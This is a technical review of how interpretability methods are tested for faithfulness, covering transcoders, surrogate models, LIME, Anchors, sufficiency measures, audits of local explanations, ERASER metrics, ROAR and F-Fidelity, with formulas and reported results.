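Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. They now often study a more readable proxy instead of the original network. One common proxy is the transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input while using only a few of its own units at a time, so that researchers can give each unit a meaning. Replacing the original layers with transcoders produces a "replacement model".

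A proxy may reproduce the original model's behaviour through different mechanisms, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the proxy fidelity problem in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If researchers search a proxy for circuits involved in deception and find none, they can't conclude that the original has none.

Olah (2025) constructs such a case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, and a transcoder normally learns the same computation. But when one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that recognised it and produced a memorised answer. The original layer has no such unit. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but warns that such a substitute mechanism may generalise differently on unfamiliar data. Each transcoder replaces only one step of the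 computation, which somewhat limits how far the mechanisms can diverge.

Even the behavioural match between a simplified model and the original depends on where it is measured. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces its layer's output from how well the full replacement model reproduces the original's predictions, and finds that the two can diverge.

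Some researchers still treat matching outputs as evidence about mechanisms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one type of circuit is absent from the smallest of four language models. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of tokens (words or parts of words), so the paper rules out a poor replacement as the reason for the absence. But by Barez and colleagues' argument, a replacement could reach 98.7% and still lack a circuit that the original has.

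### The linearity score

A surrogate can also match a network closely but miss the gain in accuracy that justifies using the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh measures the match with a linearity score, the R² between a network and the linear formula that best imitates it. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a linear formula. Eshbaugh compares the network and its surrogate with a baseline, a linear regression trained directly on the true values. The last three columns show the R² between each model's predictions and those true values.

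| Data | Linearity score | Baseline R² | Network R² | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, x·sin(x) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic curve is a check that the score is low when a network is clearly nonlinear. On the insurance data, the network outperforms the baseline by 0.09, but the surrogate predicts costs less accurately than the baseline.

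That last result is puzzling. If the surrogate and the baseline were each the best linear fit to their targets, they could differ only by the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That part would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 of variance the network leaves unexplained, so a simple linear correction would raise the network's R² to about 0.98. Some of the shortfall seems more likely to come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models. The loss of the network's advantage is easier to explain, since a linear surrogate cannot reproduce whatever makes the network better than the best linear formula.

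One could argue that the surrogate was meant to describe the network, mistakes included, not to predict costs. *Faithful to What?* accepts that fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour. The surrogate can tell an insurer roughly what the network will output for a typical customer, but not why the network is worth using instead of a formula, because that depends on the 8% of the network's variance that the surrogate misses.

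For his third data set, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network and surrogate on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then introduced a shift in the data by also testing them on the richest 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, even though the network predicted prices better in the middle group and the surrogate predicted them better in the richest. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the richest.

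In the poorest 10%, fidelity fell to 0.29. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network being highly nonlinear there. But R² also falls when a network's outputs vary less, so a narrower range of predicted prices could explain some of the drop.

### Tests on shifted data

The most direct defence is to measure fidelity on a population that differs from the one used to make the explanation. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with bail records from two states, student records from two school districts and patient records from two counties. They explained a neural network using one group and scored the explanations on the other. For three existing methods, fidelity was 12 to 23% lower than on the data used to fit the explanations. They did not compare it with fidelity on held-out data from the same group, so the drop combines ordinary overfitting with the effect of the change in population.

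They also built explanations to withstand shifts. Ordinary fitting minimises the average disagreement with the model on the data at hand. Their method minimises the disagreement under the worst shift δ in a chosen set:

minimise over E: max over δ of the average disagreement between E(x + δ) and the model's output for x + δ

The fidelity of these robust explanations fell by at most about 7%, but it was sometimes low to begin with. On the bail data, a single robust logistic regression scored 0.61 on the first state and 0.59 on the second, where the best existing method scored 0.66. Lakkaraju and colleagues got 0.82 and 0.77 by fitting a separate robust set of rules to each of several subgroups, but the reader then has several models to understand. They also acknowledge that one often doesn't know in advance which shifts will matter.

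### Tests where rival explanations disagree

The most useful cases for choosing between two explanations are those where their predictions differ. Suppose a rule based on income band and a rule based on postcode disagree about one applicant in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such applicant. The analyst could instead take a real application, change only the postcode so that the two rules disagree, and run it through the model. If the decision stays the same, the postcode rule is wrong about that case. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, recommends tests of this kind for interpretability, in which researchers change the data so that the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail.

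For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to judge whether bracket sequences were valid. In the training data, a model could succeed either by checking that the brackets nested properly or by counting whether there were as many opening as closing brackets. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out sequences. But when tested on 1,000 sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly, some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected nearly all.

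A third group of models followed neither rule and instead classified sequences by whether the first bracket was an opening one. These models couldn't have used that shortcut on ordinary sequences, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Tests on unusual inputs can therefore reveal a rule that the model doesn't use on ordinary ones. These tests also require someone to have thought of the rival explanation, and the edited inputs may be unrealistic, as in tests that delete features.

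### Interventions inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test a proposed mechanism by changing it. Barez and colleagues suggest checking proxies with interchange interventions, in which researchers run the model on one input but replace an internal value with the value from another input. If the explanation is right about where the bank's model represents income, replacing a low earner's value there with a high earner's should turn a refusal into an approval.

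*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers can use a transcoder's units to choose an intervention but observe its effect in the original model. If the transcoder misrepresents the original, the predicted effects will tend not to appear, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder.

Olah tries a related approach during training. The transcoder has to match both the layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised answer in the toy example. Olah doesn't expect, or even want, an exact match in real models, where individual neurons help represent several things at once.

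Some evidence suggests that knowledge of causal mechanisms carries over to new data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly. On unfamiliar inputs, internal features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without regard to causation.

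Yet an intervention can give different results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket models to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on ordinary sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the tricky sequences were substantial, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some attention patterns that reliably indicated a nesting model interfered with the nesting rule, since models with these patterns did better once the researchers removed them. Such a pattern helps predict what a model will do, but it would be wrong to present it as the cause.

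More than one explanation can pass every intervention test. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched a network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements that passed the interchange tests perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

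## LIME and Anchors, which explain single predictions

A local explanation covers only one prediction and the inputs close to it, whereas a simplified model of a whole network has to be accurate for every kind of input. A bank's model might weigh income and debt in a complicated way across all applicants, but small changes to either may have simple effects for one applicant.

Because LIME and Anchors explain each input separately, a held-out test needs new inputs to explain and, for each one, new neighbours on which to compare the explanation with the model. Few data sets contain many cases close to any given input, so testers usually generate neighbours by altering the input, then run the model on them. They can generate as many as they like, which makes overfitting easy to avoid, but they have to decide which altered inputs count as neighbours.

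### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear surrogate around one input. For a model that classifies product reviews, it works as follows:

1. Represent the review as a list of the words it contains.
2. Delete a random selection of the words, and repeat this thousands of times.
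3. Run the model on each altered review and record the probability it gives.
4. Give more weight to altered reviews that are closer to the original.
5. Select a small number of words, such as ten, with lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero), then fit their coefficients by least squares.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

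Here x is the original review, z is an altered one, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words z still contains. D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An altered review at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, which limits what it can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of patches can't explain the label, because no particular patch is responsible for it.

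Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the samples LIME generates and showing users the result. LIME also fits the explanation to those samples, so testing it on newly generated ones would be stricter.

### Neighbourhood fidelity

The usual score for a local surrogate is neighbourhood fidelity. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define it as the expected squared error over a stated distribution N around the input x:

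F(f, g, N) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from N

Lower scores are better, despite the name. For example, the model f(x) = x² can be explained at x = 1 by its tangent, g(x) = 2x − 1. The explanation's error at any point is (x − 1)², so its squared error averages r⁴/5 over the interval from 1 − r to 1 + r. That is 0.00002 for r = 0.1 and 0.2 for r = 1, so the same explanation of the same prediction scores 10,000 times worse on the wider interval. Part of the increase is due to the model's outputs varying more there. R², which adjusts for that variation, falls less, from 0.999 to 0.86.

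An explanation can also score well over a neighbourhood and be wrong at its centre. The straight line that best fits x² over the wider interval has an average squared error of 0.09, less than half the tangent's. But at the centre, x = 1, the line gives 1.33, while the model outputs 1.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found a similar pattern when it applied LIME to a total of 250 cases across ten random splits of Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The surrogates matched the model markedly less well near the explained input than across the full neighbourhood. The paper recommends reporting the average together with the error at the input and in any region that matters for the explanation's purpose.

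Researchers still choose neighbourhoods in different ways. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures the root mean squared error on 50,000 synthetic samples within a maximum radius. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores fidelity on altered copies of each test case. It separately measures stability, which is how much the explanation changes when LIME draws different random samples. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. In the x² example, just doubling the radius quadruples the root mean squared error.

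### The original tests of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, and explained their predictions on another 400 of each. They began with logistic regressions and decision trees whose predictions they could trace to specific words, at most ten for any review. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. This score does not penalise wrong additions, so if a model used only four words, LIME could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

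Another experiment tested whether explanations predict the effect of changing the input. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. A simulated user then judged from the explanation alone which predictions to trust. Across four types of model and both kinds of review, LIME's F1 score was between 92 and 97%. A gradient-based method scored between 82 and 94%, and explanations made of ten randomly chosen words scored about 15%.

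The random baseline is weak because, with random words, the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word, and ten random words avoid all untrustworthy words only about 6% of the time. The gradient method is a fairer comparison, and LIME's advantage over it was as small as two points.

The researchers also tested LIME with people. They used two classifiers that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on details such as message headers. The second, trained on cleaned data, was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Crowdworkers who saw explanations were good at picking the second classifier, whereas choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have favored the first. No group saw the posts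 without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

In a smaller study, 27 graduate students examined a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

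### How Anchors works

A reader of a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to. The word "not" may count towards a positive prediction in one sentence and against it in another. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced LIME's linear formula with a rule, called an anchor, that includes the conditions under which it applies. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the model predicts "positive" if "not" and "bad" are both present. If either word is missing, the rule gives no prediction.

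Two numbers describe an anchor, and both come from altered copies of the input:

precision = share of the copies satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original

coverage = share of all copies that satisfy the rule

Suppose 120 of 1,000 altered reviews satisfy a rule, and the model gives 116 of these the original prediction. The rule's coverage is 12% and its precision is 97%. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives a real anchor with these values, a set of four words that explains why a model rated a restaurant review positive.

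The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling, drawing more samples where it is unclear which candidate is best, and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. Among the rules that reach 95% precision with high confidence, it returns the one with the greatest coverage. The precision guarantee applies to the altered copies, which may not resemble real inputs.

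Some anchors are too narrow to tell a reader much. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, occupation and marital status. *A Sea of Words* proves that, even for simple if-then models, an anchor can also omit a word the model depends on if the word occurs too often in the text. This is probably because random replacement rarely removes every occurrence.

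### Whether Anchors helped people predict new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users on three data sets about income, re-arrest after prison and loan defaults, with three models for each. They produced explanations for validation cases and applied them to a separate test set. Anchors had an average precision of 93 to 99.7%, so the 95% target roughly held on real cases. But the average anchor applied to only 1 to 29% of them.

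A simulated user who applied LIME's formulas to every test case was right 66 to 81% of the time. This user had to answer the hard cases too, so the researchers also let the user abstain, with a cut-off tuned to match the precision of Anchors. LIME then covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine combinations and fewer in four. Real users could not tune the cut-off this way, because doing so requires the model's outputs on the test set.

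In the user study, 26 students predicted what models would output on unseen cases. The models predicted income, predicted re-arrest, or answered questions about two images. Students could answer "I don't know" and were told to predict only when very confident.

| Task and number of explanations seen | LIME: cases answered | LIME: answers correct | Anchors: cases answered | Anchors: answers correct |
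|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 87.4% |
| Re-arrest, one | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63.1% | 72.9% | 45.4% | 95.8% |
| First image, one | 71.5% | 57.5% | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Second image, one | 54.2% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

Students with anchors gave more reliable answers in four of the six comparisons and were faster in all six, but they answered fewer cases every time. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly, which was higher with LIME in every row. With one explanation on the income task, students using LIME were right on about 61% of cases and wrong on 28%, while those using anchors were right on 43% and never wrong. Without any explanation, students were right on 44% and wrong on 36%.

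On this task, students learned from anchors when not to answer, but anchors did not increase the number of cases they could predict. Knowing when not to answer is useful if mistakes are serious. The sample is small, however. If half the students saw each type of explanation, the 100% is based on about 56 answers from 13 people.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and Frost propose two measures that use real cases instead of altered copies. Consistency is the probability that two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that a case gets the same prediction as another case whose explanation applies to it, even if its own explanation is different. Suppose an image classifier's label "savannah" is explained by the presence of a zebra. This explanation is fully sufficient only if the classifier labels every image with a zebra "savannah", including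 one whose own explanation mentions a baobab tree. For anchors, sufficiency equals average precision on the real distribution.

The estimator goes through n sampled cases. For case i, let aᵢ be the number of sampled cases to which its explanation applies, including itself, and sᵢ the number of those that get the same prediction:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − 1) / (aᵢ − 1), counting a term as 0 if aᵢ = 1

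One anchor on the Adult data applied to 1,690 test records, of which 1,655 had the same prediction, so its term is 1,654/1,689, or 0.98. A looser anchor for the same person applied to 7,438 records and scored 0.95. The stricter anchor was three percentage points more precise but applied to less than a quarter as many records.

Counting unmatched explanations as 0 makes the estimate conservative. An explanation that highlights every word of a review is perfectly sufficient by definition, but it scored 0 because no other review matched it. SHAP, a feature attribution method with provably perfect consistency, scored 0.02 on the Adult data because its exact values almost never recur. Rounding the values raised its score to 0.95.

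The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many different explanations there are. Dasgupta and Frost bound the estimator's mean squared error by

4/n + (Σ p(π) × e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

where p(π) is the share of cases that receive explanation π and q(π) the share to which it applies. The second term is large when many explanations are rare. In an experiment with a decision tree that served as its own explanation, the true score was 1. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9. If every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5.

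The best method can also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and Frost divided the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

### Generalising from a limited set of real cases

LIME can draw new samples for every explanation, but some methods fit all their explanations to the same limited set of real cases, giving nearby cases more weight. These explanations can overfit. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study this risk with a modified score called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity:

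MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²], with x a real case and x′ drawn from its neighbourhood

The explanation made for a nearby point x′ has to predict the model's output at the real case x. This keeps the test points realistic, whereas ordinary neighbourhood fidelity may give a high score to an explanation for matching the model on inputs that never occur.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on new cases is at most the error on the m fitting cases plus a term proportional to ρ × R × ln m. R measures how flexible the local formulas are and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ ranges from 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide to √m if none overlap. In a simple setting with 10,000 cases and neighbourhoods that each contain 1% of the data, ρ is about 10. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the extra term is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for full overlap and 1 for none.

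Narrow neighbourhoods are easier to fit but contain few cases to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted explanations of neural networks on half of the networks' test data and scored the explanations on the other half. They did worse there, and on most data sets the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. The theorem concerns the average over all explanations, so a single explanation can still be poor. For images, where neighbourhoods hardly overlap, the bound is too loose to be useful.

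### Auditing explanations from outside

Customers and campaign groups usually see only the decisions and explanations that a company gives them. The company controls both the model and the explainer, and can manipulate the explanations to look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases outsiders would need to check the explanations.

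They treat an explanation as a region around an input plus a simple classifier for that region. An explanation fails if it disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of the real cases in its region, and the audit estimates how many explanations fail. The auditor divides the collected cases into two sets and tests the explanations from one set on the cases in the other. This works only if enough cases fall inside each region. If λ is the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region, the number of cases that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

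1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the tolerated errors in the threshold and in the estimated share. A worst-case lower bound shows that the dependence on 1/λ is nearly unavoidable.

In high dimensions λ can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to a second class. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either is wrong on at least a sixth of the region's cases or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20, so a bank with 20 features and a million customers would probably have no other customer in the region.

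The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same difficulty with images, since an explanation of one photograph would rarely predict the model's output for another. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few features. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), whose results also apply to auditing anchors, adds support for their negative conclusion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for giving auditors more access to the model. Even letting auditors submit new inputs would help, because they could then generate cases inside each region, although these might be unrealistic.

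### Training a model to be easier to explain

A developer who finds that local explanations fit poorly can change the model instead of the explainer. Plumb and colleagues add a penalty for poor neighbourhood fidelity to the ordinary training objective:

minimise (1/N) Σ [prediction error on case i + γ × penalty around case i]

ExpO computes the penalty by sampling points around a training case, running the model on them, fitting a linear formula to the outputs and taking the fit's mean squared error. Training then reduces both the prediction loss and the penalty, with γ setting the balance between them.

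Plumb and colleagues measured the effect on test cases from seven regression data sets. The penalty reduced the neighbourhood error of LIME's explanations by 28 to 97%, and the models predicted the true values about as accurately as before, or better. On one housing data set, LIME's error fell from 0.140 to 0.057.

For the normally trained models, the neighbourhood error was almost the same as the error at the explained input alone. This suggests that much of the neighbourhood error was a constant offset, like that of the line fitted to x². An offset worsens the score but does not affect the coefficients, which users read.

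ExpO optimises the same metric used to evaluate it, so a test with people is more informative. Plumb and colleagues asked crowdworkers to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with an updated explanation after each change. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one (p = 0.001). Twenty-eight said the ExpO model's explanations were more useful, 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. The two conditions used different models, so some of the gain may have come from the ExpO model responding more predictably to changes. ExpO also cannot improve explanations of a model already in use, because it replaces that model.

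## Testing feature attributions by removing inputs

A LIME explanation is a formula, so a tester can calculate the output it implies for an altered input. Most other feature attributions don't come with a formula. If a heatmap over a film review gives "excellent" 0.6 and "the" 0.01, those numbers alone don't imply any particular output for another review, so the tester has to decide what they mean before checking them.

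One reading of a feature attribution is that the model's score should fall when the highest-ranked words are removed. Another is that the score should hold when only those words remain. A stricter reading treats the numbers as forecasts of how much the score will change when particular words are removed. Altered copies of the input can test all three readings, and they count as held-out data if the attribution method did not use them.

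### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define metrics for the first two readings. They apply to a rationale, a selection of words offered as the reason for a prediction. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and R the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

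sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it should lower the score, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the rationale alone should preserve the score. To get a rationale from an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-ranked words, where k is the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same data set. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, they also average the metrics over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

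Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the numbers themselves. For an attribution φ and a random alteration I of the input:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

When the alteration deletes words, φ·I is the sum of the deleted words' attributions, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

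Suppose a review contains the words "excellent" and "superb", and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. Either word alone keeps the score at 0.9, but without both it drops to 0.5. The explanation "excellent" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which suggests that the word has no influence. Both results are correct, since the word is enough for the prediction but the model can do without it. An explanation that lists both words scores 0 on sufficiency and 0.4 on comprehensiveness.

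Infidelity depends on which deletions the tester chooses. If the tester deletes one of the two words at a time, the score never changes, so the best attribution gives both words 0. If the tester always deletes both, any two numbers that add up to 0.4 have an infidelity of 0, including 0.4 for "excellent" and 0 for "superb". With all three deletions equally common, the best attribution gives each word about 0.13 and still has an infidelity of 0.018, because the attributions are added together, while the score drops only when both words are deleted.

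Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal for a different kind of alteration. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature, are optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which deletes features one by one, is optimal for single deletions, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting of all possible subsets. The tester's choice of alterations therefore partly determines which method scores best.

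Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels from a photograph removes little information, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. They suggest deleting square patches instead.

### Scores on seven text data sets

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking words on seven data sets: attention (the weights a network gives to words when it combines them), gradients, and LIME. They also ranked words at random as a baseline. The table gives the averaged metrics for film reviews and for FEVER, a task of checking claims against source texts.

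| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Random words did just as well as attention on FEVER, where attention scored 0.122. Without the random row, a reader might take that score for a reasonable result. Which method is better also depends on the metric. On both data sets, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, as they did on three of the other five.

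LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven data sets. This probably overstates its advantage, because LIME and the metrics both work by deleting words, which makes the evaluation partly circular.

The three methods ranked differently again on agreement with people. On the film reviews, attention was the most plausible, meaning that it came closest to the passages human annotators had marked, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME was only slightly closer to those passages than random.

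On one reading-comprehension data set, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was on average more confident when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole text. The rest of the text may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may respond unpredictably to fragments, which it was never trained on.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Deleting part of an input can produce an input unlike any real one, such as a photograph with thousands of grey dots. If the model's accuracy then falls, the tester can't tell whether the deleted pixels mattered or whether the model performs poorly on such unusual images.

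Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of intact test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed. About 63 of the 76 points lost were due to the original network's unfamiliarity with such images.

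Under these conditions almost any attribution appears to work, because deleting whatever it ranks highest will damage accuracy.

### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which lets the network learn from altered images before the test:

1. Train a network and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
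3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their average accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

If the attribution has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues included two controls that don't use the trained network: a random ranking, and an edge filter that ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes around them. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). These tests, together with a reverse test that kept the top pixels, required 540 altered data sets.

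The table shows test accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels with the highest attributions. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by blocking negative signals passing back through the network. VarGrad computes gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image and takes their variance at each pixel.

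| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

When the model was retrained on the altered images, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered its accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Without retraining, all three methods had seemed to work. VarGrad did far better than random, as did a related method that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input. Hooker and colleagues observe that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove more scattered pixels.

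Part of the poor result comes from how the researchers turned attributions into rankings. They ranked pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so a pixel with a strong negative influence came last. Squaring the attributions first, which ranks pixels by the size of their influence, made all three basic methods slightly better than random. Both rankings come from the same attributions, so whether a method does worse than chance depends on how the tester ranks the pixels.

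Integrated gradients does better in the reverse test. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only its top 10% of pixels reached 62.64% accuracy, compared with 55.03% for VarGrad's top pixels and 37.24% for random ones. When its top pixels were removed instead, integrated gradients did worse than random selection. Hooker and colleagues give the reverse test less weight because it separates the methods poorly.

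### Objections to retraining

The pattern of blanked pixels can reveal the image's class. If an attribution outlines a bird, blanking its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to classify the image from the hole's shape. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) credits Rong and colleagues with identifying this leak.

Some of the ROAR results seem to show the pattern of removed pixels helping a model classify images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels it ranked most important from the Birdsnap images, accuracy was still 65.02%, almost as high as for intact images and 27 points above random removal. It seems unlikely that the remaining tenth of the pixels, ranked least important, would by themselves contain nearly everything needed to recognise a bird.

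The score also seems to depend on how smooth the attribution is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the researchers ran ROAR on small images and suspected that two methods had scored higher because their maps were smooth. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its score rose to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness and recommends more caution in using ROAR, a test that many later papers have adopted.

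A more basic objection is that retraining produces a different model. In the earlier example of the town where income and postcode always go together, imagine now that the bank's model uses only the postcode. If the tester deletes postcodes and retrains, the new model will use income and be just as accurate. ROAR would then imply that the postcode is unimportant, although the model being explained uses nothing else.

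Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they measure accuracy on a retrained network, not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the original network did not use those inputs or other inputs contain the same information. Measuring accuracy at several levels of removal should reveal this redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. By this argument, a fall in accuracy is reasonable evidence for an attribution, but the absence of a fall is weak evidence against it.

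Their own check on artificial data illustrates the problem. Each case had 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Because a is nonzero for only four of the 16 features, only those four carry information about z, but all 16 contain the shared noise η. Hooker and colleagues deleted the other 12 features first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, its accuracy held until they began deleting the four informative features. They took this as confirmation that ROAR works.

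The formula suggests a less favourable reading, because the 12 features measure the shared noise and a linear model can use them to subtract it from the other four. Deleting them should therefore hurt the original model, but the retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly showed where the information about z was, but it would have misled a user who wanted to know what the original model relied on.

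### F-Fidelity

Plain deletion tests the right model on strange inputs, while ROAR tests a new model on inputs it has learned to handle. Zheng and colleagues look for a compromise by adapting the original model to small gaps before the test:

1. Copy the explained model and continue training the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their elements masked at random.
2. Compute the attribution for each test input and select its s highest-ranked elements.
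3. Remove a random half of the selected elements, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
4. Run the copy on the result, repeat this with 50 random draws, and average the fall in accuracy.

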